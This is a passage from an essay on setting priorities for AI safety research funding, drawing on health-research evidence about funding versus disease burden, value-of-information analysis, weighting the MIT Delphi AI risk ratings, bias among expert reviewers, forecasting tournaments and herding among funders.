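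Congress had already asked for a review of how the NIH set its priorities, and the reviewers recommended paying more attention to burden. *NIH Disease Funding Levels and Burden of Disease* (Gillum, Gouveia and colleagues, 2011) repeated the comparison with funding from 2006 and found that DALYs now explained 33% of the variation in funding. AIDS received about $2.5 billion more than its burden predicted, and depression $719 million less. The income of charities devoted to a disease also helped predict its NIH funding, which suggests that organised supporters influence funding, although public worry about a disease might attract both donations and NIH money.

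*The persistence of very low correlations between NIH research funding and disease burdens* (Carter and Gevorkian, 2024) is the newest study across the NIH. In its data, which run from the 1990s to 2019, DALYs explained an average of 13% of the variation in funding among 26 conditions. The study left out HIV because its funding was so high relative to its burden that it dominated the results.

Most of the fall from 39% to 13% comes from a change of method. The earlier studies used logarithms, which stop a few heavily funded diseases from dominating the result, and Carter and Gevorkian did not. Their figure never exceeded 23%, even for the years in which the earlier studies had found 39% and 33%. *Allocation of National Institutes of Health Funding by Disease Category* (Ballreich, Gross and colleagues, 2021) applied one method to two years and found similar correlations between funding and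 burden, 0.30 in 2008 and 0.34 in 2019, so the link has probably been weak all along.

Carter and Gevorkian identify one recent change, in 2016, when the US government set aside a large increase for research on Alzheimer's disease, though the disease's share of the burden had not grown. Some researchers responded by mentioning Alzheimer's in grant applications that had little to do with it. A funder that announced weights for AI risks could expect applicants to do the same, for example by presenting cybersecurity projects as research on loss of control.

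In *Global distribution of research efforts, disease burden, and the effects of US funding cuts*, Schmallenbach, Bley and colleagues (2025) measured research worldwide by counting articles instead of dollars. They sorted 8.6 million articles by disease and compared each disease's share of articles with its share of DALYs. The mismatch halved between 1999 and 2019. When they recalculated the trend with research held at its 1999 pattern, the mismatch shrank just as fast, but it did not shrink at all when they held the burden fixed instead. The improvement had therefore come almost entirely from a fall in the burden of infectious diseases. Researchers had hardly changed what they worked on, even when the comparison allowed them ten years to react.

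COVID-19 was an exception. Respiratory infections and tuberculosis, the category that includes it, accounted for 8% of the world's DALYs in 2019 and 16% in 2021, while their share of disease research rose from 3% to between 12% and 14%. Researchers can evidently change subject within two years if the emergency is obvious and funding is available.

### The 10/90 gap

The most quoted figure in this field is the "10/90 gap", which goes back to the independent Commission on Health Research for Development. In 1990 the commission found "a gross mismatch" between the burden of illness and investment in research (Weisz and Tousignant, 2019, *International-Health Research and the Emergence of Global Health*). Less than 10% of the world's health research spending went on the health problems of developing countries, which had more than 90% of preventable deaths (Viergever, 2013, *The mismatch between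 the health research and development (R&D) that is needed*).

People who repeated the figure often changed its meaning. In a later version, 10% of the money goes to diseases that cause 90% of the burden. That is a different claim, because people in poor countries also get cancer and heart disease, which rich countries study intensively. The original numbers are uncertain. *Poverty-related and neglected diseases* gives them as less than 5% of spending and 93% of preventable deaths, and calls them an assumption. Schmallenbach and colleagues note that researchers have debated the basis of the figure, though they agree that many high-burden diseases get too little attention.

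*Poverty-related and neglected diseases* gives a more careful calculation for 26 diseases, which cause 14% of the global burden and get 1.3% of research spending. That is about 9% of what they would get if spending were proportional to burden. The slogan implies 11%, so it was roughly right about how underfunded these diseases are, but wrong about their share of the global burden.

A campaign group's pamphlet, *Diseases of poverty and the 10/90 Gap*, raises the more basic objection that cheap treatments already exist for most diseases of poverty. Praziquantel, which cures the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, costs about 30 cents per child per year. If children go without it, a new drug may not be what they need. There is still room for research on delivery, but the example shows that a large burden can persist for reasons unrelated to a shortage of science.

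### When a fair share is the wrong share

Road injuries cause between 2% and 3% of the world's DALYs. Wang points out that a strict fair-share rule would give road injury research the same percentage of the health research budget, although safer roads, lower speed limits and helmet laws would probably do more good than research. Other problems may have no promising line of research, or only a very expensive one.

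A problem may also have plenty of money already. Viergever argues that the need for research depends on the size of the burden, on what knowledge or products are missing, and on what research is under way. The figures he collected for 2011 show how far spending can depart from burden:

| Disease | Research funding | Global DALYs | Dollars per DALY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leprosy | $8M | 6,000 | 1,401 |
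| Dengue | $249M | 0.8M | 302 |
| HIV | $1,117M | 81.5M | 14 |
| Malaria | $596M | 82.7M | 7 |
| Diarrhoeal diseases | $169M | 89.5M | 2 |
| Rheumatic fever | $1M | 10.1M | 0.1 |

Leprosy looks heavily overfunded relative to its burden, but that burden is small partly because earlier research produced an effective combination of drugs. Judging a field by its ratio of money to burden penalises it for succeeding. The same would happen in AI if security research prevented thefts of model weights and a funder concluded from the lack of thefts that the research was unnecessary. The low funding for rheumatic fever is harder to justify, and there should at least be a reason for spending only a million dollars on research into a disease that accounts for ten million DALYs.

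The burden figures depend on how researchers assign causes. The Global Burden of Disease study, the main source of DALY estimates, assigns each death to exactly one cause so that the deaths add up to the right total. If someone with HIV dies of tuberculosis, the death counts under HIV, so it gives a funder who follows the figures no reason to look for better antibiotics. Smoking is not on the list of causes, so deaths from it appear under lung cancer, heart disease and other illnesses, and the funders for each illness might leave research on quitting to the others. Wang concludes that the study's categories steer money towards drugs and away from public health.

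### The burden that research could avert

In 1996 a committee convened by the World Health Organization proposed a better starting point in WHO's *Investing in health research and development* (1996). It divided the burden of a disease according to what stands in the way of removing it. Imagine a disease that would cost 1,000 DALYs a year if nobody did anything. A cheap treatment prevents half the harm in the people it reaches, but it reaches only 60% of them:

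| Part of the burden | DALYs | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Already averted by the cheap treatment | 300 | Keeping it going |
| Avertable by giving the cheap treatment to everyone | 200 | Research on delivery |
| Avertable only with an existing but very expensive treatment | 250 | Research to lower its cost |
| Not avertable with anything that exists | 250 | Research to discover something new |

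A burden study would report only the 700 DALYs that remain. The breakdown gives a funder much more information, because another disease with the same 700 DALYs might need only the delivery of existing treatments. The committee also asked how much scientists knew about the problem, how cost-effective a new treatment was likely to be, and how much research was already under way. These questions cover tractability and neglectedness, which the fair-share principle leaves out.

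David Fraser (2000), in *Overlooked opportunities for investing in health research and development*, listed four situations in which the committee's model fails. All four are common in AI safety:

- Little is known about the problem, as with AI systems that pursue goals of their own.
- The present way of controlling it cannot last. Human review of a model's output, for example, may stop working once the output is too long or too difficult to check.
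- A complex risk factor affects many problems at once, as competition between AI companies does.
- The burden and the means of dealing with it vary greatly from place to place.

The breakdown is still useful for AI, at least as a set of questions. If companies already have a safeguard against some misuse but don't install it, paying for a cleverer safeguard may achieve nothing.

### What information is worth

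Value-of-information analysis, which health economists borrowed from decision theory, starts from a decision instead of a burden. Someone has to choose between options without knowing some relevant fact. Research that revealed the fact might lead to a better choice, and the expected improvement is what the research is worth. If d is the decision, θ the unknown fact and V the value of the outcome, the expected value of perfect information is:

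EVPI = E[max V(d, θ)] − max E[V(d, θ)]

The first term is the average result if the decision-maker learns θ and then picks the best option. The second is the result of picking the option that looks best now. Health economists multiply the difference by the number of patients the decision will affect. If the total is less than the cost of a study, the study isn't worth doing.

Here is an invented case. With the same money, a funder can get companies to adopt an existing safeguard that will avert 20 units of harm, or develop a new one that has a 25% chance of averting 60 units and will otherwise avert none. The new safeguard is worth 15 units on average, so the funder should choose the existing one. If a test could first reveal whether the new safeguard works, the funder would choose it in the 25% of cases where it does:

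(0.25 × 60 + 0.75 × 20) − 20 = 10

A perfect test is worth 10 units, half as much as the existing safeguard, and a test that is right 80% of the time is worth 5. But if the new safeguard could avert at most 18 units, the funder would choose the existing one regardless of the result, so no test would be worth anything, however large the underlying danger.

A dangerous-capability evaluation, such as a test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, reduces harm only if a bad result would lead the company to delay the release or add protections, or lead a government to step in. A funder considering spending another $10 million on such tests should therefore ask who would act on the results.

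The method suits research that helps people choose among existing options. Alignment theory is meant to create new options, and an analyst can include it only by guessing what they might be worth. The probabilities in the formula also usually come from experts in AI safety, so this method doesn't remove the need for the panel either.

### Turning AI severity ratings into weights

The nearest thing to burden figures for AI comes from the MIT-led Delphi study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, in which each expert spread 100 points over five levels of harm for the next five years. Its five most severe risks show how much depends on the scale. In the table, $100 million goes to the five in proportion to their mean severity, and then in proportion to their expected harm on a scale where each level is 100 times worse than the one below:

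| Risk | Mean severity (1–5) | Share by mean severity | Chance of catastrophe | Share on the 100-times scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | $20.1M | 21.5% | $23.9M |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | $20.1M | 21.0% | $23.4M |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | $20.0M | 18.0% | $20.0M |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | $20.1M | 16.6% | $18.5M |
| False information | 3.44 | $19.8M | 12.8% | $14.2M |

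Dangerous capabilities are 1.5% worse than false information by mean severity, and about 1.7 times as bad on the steeper scale. The shares in the last column are based only on the chance of catastrophe, because including the lower levels would move each share by well under $1 million.

The mean rating hides how much the harms differ because it counts every step on the scale as equal. If an expert moves ten of 100 points from "negligible" to "minor", the mean rises by 0.1. It rises by the same amount if the expert moves ten points from "severe" to "catastrophic", though the extra harm might be some serious injuries in the first case and a million deaths in the second. The mean rating can roughly rank risks, but funders should not divide money in proportion to it.

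A steeper scale is more reasonable, but 100 is not the only defensible factor. The financial bands in the study's rubric rise about a hundredfold per level, with a larger jump to catastrophe, and the bands for deaths rise faster. The choice hardly matters for these five risks. Factors much larger than 100 give nearly the same ratio of 1.7, because the rubric has no level above catastrophe for a steeper scale to separate.

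The ratio is also imprecise. The 95% range for a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities is 16.9% to 26.4%, which overlaps with the range for false information, 8.9% to 18.1%. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, the ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.6. Dangerous capabilities are still worse across that range, but for most other pairs in the table the data are not precise enough to show which is worse. The 95% ranges account only for chance in which experts took part, not for the possibility that experts in general are wrong.

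A larger problem is that the same level means different amounts of harm in different columns of the rubric. The "catastrophic" level begins at a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which values a death at $100,000. The "substantial" level begins at one death or $1 million, which values a death ten times as highly. US regulators use more than $10 million per death. At that value, a million deaths equal more than $10 trillion in losses, so an expert who thinks about money needs less than a hundredth as much harm to reach "catastrophic" as one who thinks about lives.

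Harm to democracy is even harder to place. The rubric rates election interference as "minor", the same level as injuries and losses of up to $1 million. It rates "authoritarian lock-in", a dictatorship that nobody can remove, as equal to a million deaths, though Saeri and colleagues concede that 100 million might be closer. If the higher figure is right, and a tenth of the catastrophes that experts had in mind under power centralization were lock-ins, then power centralization would be about nine times as bad as dangerous capabilities and would get most of the $100 million. This assumes that all the other catastrophes on the list were as bad as a million deaths.

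### Deaths, overlaps and future people

Health researchers can check their burden estimates against death certificates. AI researchers have some records for fraud and cybercrime, but none for the outcomes that carry the most weight on a steep scale. Saeri and colleagues found more disagreement about misalignment, dangerous capabilities and power centralization, which have no historical record. For these risks, allocating money by burden mostly means allocating it by expert opinion, which the fair-share principle was supposed to avoid.

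The risks on the list also overlap. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could come under dangerous capabilities or under weapons and cyberattacks, and experts may have counted it in both. Together these two risks get 47% of the money on the steep scale, but their share should be 31% if they are the same catastrophes under two names. The Global Burden of Disease study avoids double counting by assigning each death to one category, which nobody can do for deaths that haven't happened.

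Competitive dynamics contribute to the other risks, as smoking contributes to lung cancer. A race between AI companies does most of its harm by making other disasters more likely, such as the release of a model that can design weapons. Money spent on slowing the race might reduce several of the listed risks at once, and a weight on a single row can't reflect that.

The rubric also fails to separate extinction from much smaller catastrophes. Its top level starts at a million deaths and includes an "existential threat to humanity", so a risk that could kill everyone scores no higher than one that could kill a million people. This matters even if extinction is very unlikely. A 10% chance of a million deaths means 100,000 expected deaths, while a 0.1% chance of losing all eight billion people means eight million.

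Counting future people widens the gap again. About 130 million children are born each year. If that continued for 10,000 years, extinction would prevent 1.3 trillion lives, roughly 160 times the number of people alive today. Some philosophers think those lives count as much as ours, while others think people who never exist lose nothing. DALYs don't help settle this, because they measure the years lost by people who exist. Health researchers disagree even about how much those people's future years should count. Early Burden of Disease studies discounted future years of life by 3% a year, and later ones stopped. At 3%, a year of life a century from now counts for about a nineteenth of one today, so discounting would remove most of the extra weight that comes from future generations. A funder's view of these questions can change its priorities far more than any survey result could.

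### Attempts at a common unit

The MIT team adapted its rubric from two earlier scales, one in the AI Harm Framework of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and one by the researcher Simon Mylius. Such scales are useful for sorting past incidents. If incident databases applied one consistently, funders would eventually have real trends for fraud, discrimination or accidents. But a severity scale only ranks harms of the same kind. Whoever puts a certain privacy breach on the same row as a certain number of deaths is judging them equally severe, usually without defending that judgment. Saeri and colleagues suggest a separate Delphi study to agree on the rows, which would at least make the argument public.

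The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit that does research and trains researchers, has tried a different unit, the quality-adjusted research year, to compare its own training programmes, workshops and competitions. It estimated how many of these years each would produce. The name resembles the quality-adjusted life year of health economics. A research year counts for more if the researcher is more productive or the topic is more relevant to safety. Someone twice as productive as the benchmark researcher who spends a year on a topic half as relevant as the benchmark topic produces one quality-adjusted year.

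Counting quality-adjusted years of research is a sensible way to compare two courses that prepare students for similar work. It helps much less in choosing between subfields, because the answer depends on the relevance weights, which are what the funder wanted to find out. If a funder decides that a year of work on interpretability is worth three years on unlearning, the calculation will favour interpretability. The unit also measures research done rather than harm averted, so a subfield could accumulate thousands of quality-adjusted years without producing anything that a company installs.

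Health economics also began with weak data. In 1990, Christopher Murray, who later led the Global Burden of Disease project, complained that quantitative attempts to set health priorities had been "unsophisticated" (quoted in Weisz and Tousignant). Better data followed, partly because the World Bank paid for them. Data on the more common AI harms may improve in the same way. Better records won't help much with catastrophes, because the aim is to prevent them before any occur.

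### Weights as a test

Every budget implies weights, so funders can't avoid them. The best argument for a formula is that a funder who refuses to write the weights down may end up with ones set by habit or by whoever lobbies hardest. The NIH's experience suggests that this danger is real. The argument against is that the formula for AI would rest on a rubric whose exchange rates vary by a factor of ten from one level to another, and on a view about future people that many of those affected would reject.

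A funder can instead use weights to test a decision it has reached another way. Suppose it must choose between two grants of the same size. One would cut the chance of a disaster that kills a million people by 0.01 percentage points, which would save 100 lives on average. The other would prevent $500 million of fraud. The grants are equally good if a life is worth $5 million, so the funder only has to decide whether a life is worth more than that, and most people who do such calculations think it is. The 0.01-point estimate deserves checking, because if the true figure were a third of that, the break-even value would rise to $15 million and the choice would be much closer.

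The same approach can make disagreements about extinction less important. If a grant beats the alternatives even when future people are given no weight, the funder doesn't need to settle their moral status. If it does so only when future people are given full weight, the funder at least knows it is making a moral choice and can tell its donors so.

A funder can test the Delphi results this way. MIT's website lets readers switch between the chance of catastrophe and the mean severity, and all the experts also picked, without using the rubric, up to three risks that worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 27% of experts, followed by power centralization at 24%. Dangerous capabilities were in the top five, at 22%. These three risks also have the highest chances of catastrophe in the table, and all three stay above 10% when experts assume pragmatic mitigations. A funder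 can be fairly confident that they belong near the top of this panel's list, whichever measure it prefers.

The rankings of false information and competitive dynamics depend more on which measure is used. Neither was among the experts' top five concerns. Competitive dynamics tie for first place on mean severity, but the experts give them only a 7% chance of causing a catastrophe when they assume mitigations. Before cutting work on AI races for that reason, a funder should find out whether the experts had already counted the damage from a race under weapons or dangerous capabilities.

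## Do experts favour their own fields?

Burden weighting was supposed to take the decision away from experts, but for AI it still relies on their estimates. The people who know a line of safety research best are usually the ones who work on it. If they rate it highly, there are three possible explanations:

- Self-interest: a high rating may bring their field money, jobs and prestige.
- Selection: people tend to join fields that they already think are important.
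- Knowledge: insiders may have seen results or understood dangers that outsiders haven't.

Self-interest and selection bias experts towards their own field, because both raise its rating whatever its merits. Experts' knowledge of the field is the reason to ask them, and it can lower their rating as well as raise it, since they hear about the experiments that failed.

Selection can distort a survey even if everyone answers honestly. Suppose ten equally well-informed researchers rate the importance of a new subfield, and their ratings are 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4 and 5. The average is 3. The three who gave it a 4 or a 5 then go to work in it. A later survey of the people in that subfield will give an average of 4.3, even though nobody has changed their mind.

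### Evidence from grant review

Science funders face this problem whenever they ask scientists to judge proposals close to their own work. In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), the economist Danielle Li studied how it affects the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), using records of almost 100,000 grant applications. The permanent members of an NIH review committee, usually between 15 and 30 people, serve for four years. Another 10 to 20 people sit on it temporarily and have less influence. Li counted an applicant as related to a reviewer if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. She compared applicants at the same meeting who were related to the same total number of reviewers but to different numbers of permanent ones. Permanent and temporary members have similar scientific records, so any difference in the applicants' success should come from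 the reviewers' influence, not the quality of the applications.

Li also needed to know how good the rejected applications were. Researchers often apply with nearly finished work and publish it even if the NIH turns them down, so she matched applications to later articles by the same applicant and counted the citations. This let her separate reviewers' bias, which would help all related applicants, from their expertise, which would help the strong ones and hurt the weak ones.

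She found that committees favoured related applicants but were also better at recognising good work by them. In an earlier draft, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (2013), she estimated that each additional related permanent committee member raised an applicant's chance of funding by 3.1%, the same effect as improving the application's quality by a quarter of a standard deviation. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) reports her estimate that excluding closely linked reviewers would lower the average quality of funded projects by about 3%.

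That is a small net benefit, and in the published paper Li says only that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harm from bias. Her measure of quality may also overrate applicants related to the reviewers. If these applicants and the reviewers belong to a group whose members cite one another, their work will collect more citations than equally good work by others.

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, found that reviewers gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own work. They ran an experiment within a real grant competition on endocrine disease at a US medical school. The organisers randomly assigned about 15 of the 150 proposals to each of 142 researchers, who scored them independently and without knowing who had written them. To measure how close each proposal was to a reviewer's work, Boudreau and colleagues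 compared the proposal's standard medical keywords with those of the reviewer's publications.

On a scale from 1 to 10, the closest reviewers scored proposals about one point lower than the most distant reviewers did, which is a large effect given that the standard deviation of all the scores was 2.6. Ranking the proposals by the closest reviewers' scores instead of everyone's would have moved the average proposal about 32 places out of 150.

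Boudreau and colleagues think that anyone can see a proposal's merits, but that it takes an expert to see many of its flaws. They found little sign that reviewers were marking down their competitors. Scores fell steadily as proposals got closer to a reviewer's own work, with no sudden drop for the very closest, and senior and junior reviewers behaved alike. *Artificial intelligence technologies to support research assessment* (2022), a literature review, cites one other study in which reviewers were stricter near their own area, but describes the evidence as coming from limited contexts.

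The two studies differ in several ways that could explain their results:

| | Li | Boudreau and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as close | The reviewer has cited the applicant | The reviewer has published on similar topics |
| Applicant's name | Known to the reviewers | Hidden |
| How reviewers judge | Committee discussion, then a vote | Separate scores |
| Effect of closeness | Better chance of funding | Lower score |

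Both results can be true, because expertise helps reviewers find flaws, which lowers the scores they give, while loyalty to a person or a school of thought raises them. Boudreau and colleagues hid applicants' names and limited the competition to one disease, so loyalty could have little effect on the scores. An NIH reviewer knows who submitted each application and can argue for it. The same reviewer might find more faults in a colleague's proposal than an outsider would and still want the committee to fund it.

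A survey of AI subfields resembles NIH review in one important way: respondents know when they are rating their own field. An expert can also find fewer flaws in a label such as "interpretability" than in a six-page proposal. Both make favouritism more likely than it was in Boudreau and colleagues' experiment, though survey respondents have no committee to persuade.

### Newer studies

*Expert predictions and errors in research funding decisions* (Franzoni, Guerini and Stanaj, 2024) found signs of both knowledge and favouritism among reviewers at the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large Danish funder. The study analysed 16,636 evaluations of 5,769 proposals and followed the funded projects for at least five years. Scores from reviewers who knew the topic well predicted how a project would turn out, while other reviewers' scores had no significant relationship with the results. When scores were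 sorted into five equal groups, an expert score one group lower was associated with 63% fewer citations.

The experts were also slightly more generous than the others. Their negative opinions were generally accurate, but their positive ones were often far off. This suggests funders should give more weight to an insider's doubts about a field than to their enthusiasm. Franzoni and colleagues could not tell whether the experts overestimated their field's importance or deliberately promoted weak projects. The foundation had also chosen reviewers partly for their expertise, so the experts may have received proposals whose results were easier to predict. *Causal Impact of Content-Aligned Expertise on Grant Peer-Review Predictive Performance*, a registered experiment, avoids this problem by assigning proposals to reviewers at random.

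*Homophily in grant evaluations* (Fuchs-Schündeln and Holub, 2026) has the cleanest method. It covers all 37,073 applications to the European Research Council from 2019 to 2023 and compares the scores that different reviewers gave the same proposal, allowing for some reviewers being more lenient than others. Reviewers who shared both the applicant's citizenship and country of work scored the project 0.16 points higher on a five-point scale. A shared gender added only 0.02 points. These differences are small, but having one more panel member with the applicant's citizenship and country of work was associated with a one-percentage-point rise in the chance of funding, from a base of about 14%.

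This favouritism is towards compatriots rather than a field, and it remained just as strong when Fuchs-Schündeln and Holub accounted for how close the reviewer's work was to the proposal. But they also tested whether reviewers simply knew more about applicants from their own country, and the same test would work in AI surveys. Reviewers with better knowledge should have given compatriots more very low scores as well as more very high ones. Only the very high scores were more common, which looks more like favouritism.

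Outsiders can be biased too, particularly if they are competing for the same funding. *Community review* examined grant rounds in an open-science community where 65% of the reviewers had entered their own projects. Those reviewers gave significantly lower scores than reviewers who had not entered a project. Scores also rose slightly with the reviewer's self-rated expertise, the opposite of what Boudreau and colleagues found.

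### Why more insiders don't help

Li could distinguish bias from expertise because she had citations as a separate measure of quality. Nobody has such a measure for AI subfields. O'Brien and colleagues asked IAPS survey respondents to choose the categories that matched their expertise, and the experts in the MIT-led Delphi study rated only the risks they said they knew about.

Suppose that only insiders rate area j. One insider's rating is then:

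rating = q_j + d_j + error

Here q_j is the area's quality, meaning the average rating it would get from fully informed people with no attachment to it. The insiders' lean, d_j, is how far self-interest and selection push their ratings up or down. The error varies from person to person and averages out as more people answer, which leaves q_j + d_j. In this invented example, insiders give two quite different areas the same rating:

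| Area | Quality (q) | Insider lean (d) | Insiders' average | Unbiased outsiders' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 0.2 | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| B | 3.2 | 1.0 | 4.2 | 3.2 |

A survey of a thousand insiders would show a tie with a very small margin of error, but the same data would fit any other combination of quality and lean that adds up to 4.2.

Experts probably favour their own fields more in some areas than in others, which could distort a ranking by importance in a way that a uniform lean would not. A field that attracts people who want to prevent a catastrophe will select more strongly for belief in its importance than one that attracts people who enjoy the mathematics. The IAPS results are consistent with this. The people who rated double descent, a topic in the theory of deep learning, gave it an average importance of only 2.00, even though they had listed its category as part of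 their expertise. There were very few of them, but they clearly weren't promoting their field as a way to prevent severe harm.

Even a modest bias among experts towards their own fields could change the IAPS ranking a great deal, because it would affect both of the ratings that are multiplied to give the promise score. If unbiased experts would rate a sub-area 3.5 for both importance and tractability, its score should be 12.25, placing it below 44th. If insiders add half a point to each rating, the score becomes 16, which would place it above 23rd.

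Informed outsiders could reveal the lean. If they are unbiased and know as much as the insiders, then:

insiders' average − outsiders' average = d_j

In the table, this gives 0.2 for area A and 1.0 for area B. Real outsiders would meet neither condition perfectly. Suppose they rate an area k_j too low because they don't know about its best results, and another c_j too low because they compete with it for money. The difference then becomes:

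insiders' average − outsiders' average = d_j + k_j + c_j

A gap between the two groups therefore doesn't prove that insiders are biased. But a funder could use it to decide which areas to look at more closely, and could ask the insiders what they know that the outsiders don't. Fuchs-Schündeln and Holub's test would also help. If insiders have better information, their ratings of the areas they know should include both more 1s and more 5s.

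The MIT study contains a partial check of this kind, because all the experts were asked which risks worried them most, not just those who had chosen to rate a particular risk. The three risks that ranked high on both measures probably didn't do so only because of who chose to rate them. The check is weaker for obscure risks, which experts may leave out because they have never thought about them.

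### Experts against forecasters

Selection may affect estimates of the overall danger from AI as well as comparisons between subfields. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, reports that those who knew least about AI safety were also the least worried about catastrophe. Its author thinks lack of knowledge explains much of the difference. But people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about AI safety, so the same pattern could appear even if reading changed no one's mind.

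Good forecasters who don't work on AI can offer an outside view. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022. Over four months, 80 "superforecasters", who had a record of accurate short-term predictions, and 89 experts made forecasts about AI and other threats, according to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. The organisers rewarded accuracy and persuasive arguments. The median expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, according to the online reference site Longterm Wiki.

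The experts' figure is about eight times the superforecasters', and months of debate hardly brought the two groups closer. If the gap came from important facts that only the experts knew, the debate should have narrowed it. The gap may have persisted because the groups disagreed about how to reason about an unprecedented event, or because nobody expected to be proved wrong about 2100 soon.

Some of the shorter-term questions now have answers. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers scored the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate overall. The tournament had 172 questions in all, and the 38 covered subjects as different as carbon capture, nuclear weapons and AI benchmarks, according to the organisers' summary, *What did forecasters get right and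 wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

On AI, both groups expected too little progress, but the superforecasters were further off. Longterm Wiki reports that for the AI advances that did happen, the experts had given an average probability of 24.6% and the superforecasters 9.7%. A common measure of accuracy, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and what happened, with 1 for an event that occurred and 0 for one that didn't. If each group had given its average probability to every one of these advances, the scores would be:

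experts: (1 − 0.246)² ≈ 0.57

superforecasters: (1 − 0.097)² ≈ 0.82

Lower is better, and someone who answered 50% every time would have scored 0.25. Both groups therefore did badly on these questions.

This record supports the experts' case. Superforecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened, which works poorly when a technology is changing unusually fast. If they underestimated what AI would be able to do by 2025, they may also have underestimated what it could do by 2100. Franzoni and colleagues' results also suggest that predicting how research will turn out takes knowledge of the subject.

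The superforecasters can reply that the comparison counts only advances that occurred, so it favours people who expect many advances. A forecaster who gave every possible advance a 100% chance would have had a perfect score on these questions. The superforecasters were as accurate as the experts overall, despite having less specialist knowledge. Someone can also correctly predict how fast AI will improve but be wrong about whether it will kill everyone. Superforecasters have no career in AI risk to protect, whereas many of the experts presumably chose their field because they were worried about AI.

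The results so far make it harder to treat the superforecasters' lower estimate as the unbiased one, but they don't show that the experts' 3% is right. A funder can check whether the difference would change its decision. With eight billion people alive, a grant that reduced the risk of extinction by a thousandth of its present level would save 240,000 lives on average if the risk is 3%, and about 30,000 if it is 0.38%. Either way, the grant is better than one that would save 10,000 lives, but if the alternative would save 100,000, the choice depends on which estimate the funder believes.

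The tournament can't be used to correct the MIT panel's estimates, which were for the next five years and counted $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* itself describes them as "expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". Nobody has shown that AI experts exaggerate risks over so short a period, or that they are well calibrated about disasters.

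### Raters with money at stake

The Novo Nordisk Foundation bars reviewers with a potential conflict of interest from any part of the decision. This works for a single proposal because other people can judge it, but applying the same rule to whole subfields would exclude nearly everyone who knows the subject.

O'Brien and colleagues mostly invited people who had written papers on the sub-areas in the survey. Many respondents could therefore expect to benefit if they persuaded funders that another $10 million would bring progress in those sub-areas. Because answers were anonymous, nobody could gain personally by looking enthusiastic, but a high score could still help the respondent's field.

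A single respondent also had a lot of influence, because so few people rated each sub-area. Suppose four people give a sub-area 3 for both importance and tractability, and a fifth, who privately agrees, gives it 5 for both. The promise score rises from 9 to about 11.6. With 50 raters, the same exaggeration would raise it only to about 9.2. Larger panels therefore reduce the effect of one self-interested person, but not of a bias that all the insiders share.

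AI company staff know things that outsiders don't, such as how unreleased models behave and which safeguards slow a product down too much. But their employers gain if someone else pays for research that makes their products more reliable, and may lose money from mandatory audits or delayed releases. Staff might therefore overrate research on monitoring and underrate research on regulation. When they support something that would cost their employer money, their opinion deserves extra weight. About half of the respondents to Schuett and colleagues' 2023 survey worked at AI companies, yet respondents as a group strongly supported testing and risk assessment before release.

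The MIT panel included too few company staff for them to have had much effect on its averages. Saeri and colleagues say that the core research team had no competing interests, but that some panellists may have had commercial or policy interests in AI. They argue that collecting answers anonymously and reporting only group results limited the effect of those interests. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which has an obvious interest in AI-assisted fraud, paid for the study and reviewed its design, but Saeri and colleagues say it did not influence the data or the analysis.

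Anonymity protects panellists from pressure by their employers, but it doesn't stop them from favouring their own fields, and it makes favouritism harder for readers to detect. Averaging ratings cancels out the effect of panellists' interests only when those interests push the ratings in opposite directions. If everyone who rates a risk would benefit from more spending on it, the average will still be too high.

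## Do experts and funders copy one another?

A panel's errors cancel out only if its members make different errors. Shared interests can push everyone's ratings the same way, and so can herding, which means following other people's judgements in place of one's own information. Herding can be the best choice for each person, even those who are neither lazy nor afraid of standing out, and still leave the group knowing much less than its members do.

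### How a herd starts

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) shows how people who all reason correctly can come to copy one another. Suppose a new subfield is equally likely to be worth funding or not. Each funder investigates it privately and reaches the right conclusion 70% of the time. The funders then decide one at a time, and each sees the earlier decisions but not the reasons for them.

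Funder A acts on its own findings, so Funder B can infer them from A's choice. If B found the same thing, it makes the same choice. If B found the opposite, the two findings cancel out, and we can suppose that B follows its own.

Now suppose A and B have both funded the subfield, but C's findings are negative. C knows of two positive findings and one negative, which leaves a 70% chance that the subfield is worth funding, so C funds it too. C would have funded it whatever its own findings were, so D learns nothing from C's decision. D and every later funder are therefore in the same position as C. Bikhchandani and colleagues call this an informational cascade.

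A and B are both right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time. In the other 42% of cases they disagree, and C has to start again as if it were A. The chance that the herd ends up wrong is therefore:

0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.49) ≈ 15.5%

This figure stays the same however many funders join. If they had all made up their minds separately and then voted, a larger group would have done much better:

| Independent funders | Chance that the majority is wrong |
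|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 5 | 16% |
| 11 | 8% |
| 21 | 3% |
| 51 | 0.1% |

A hundred funders who copy one another are about as reliable as a vote among five independent ones. But each follower is wrong 15.5% of the time, compared with 30% if it used only its own judgment, so no funder acting alone has a reason to stop following.

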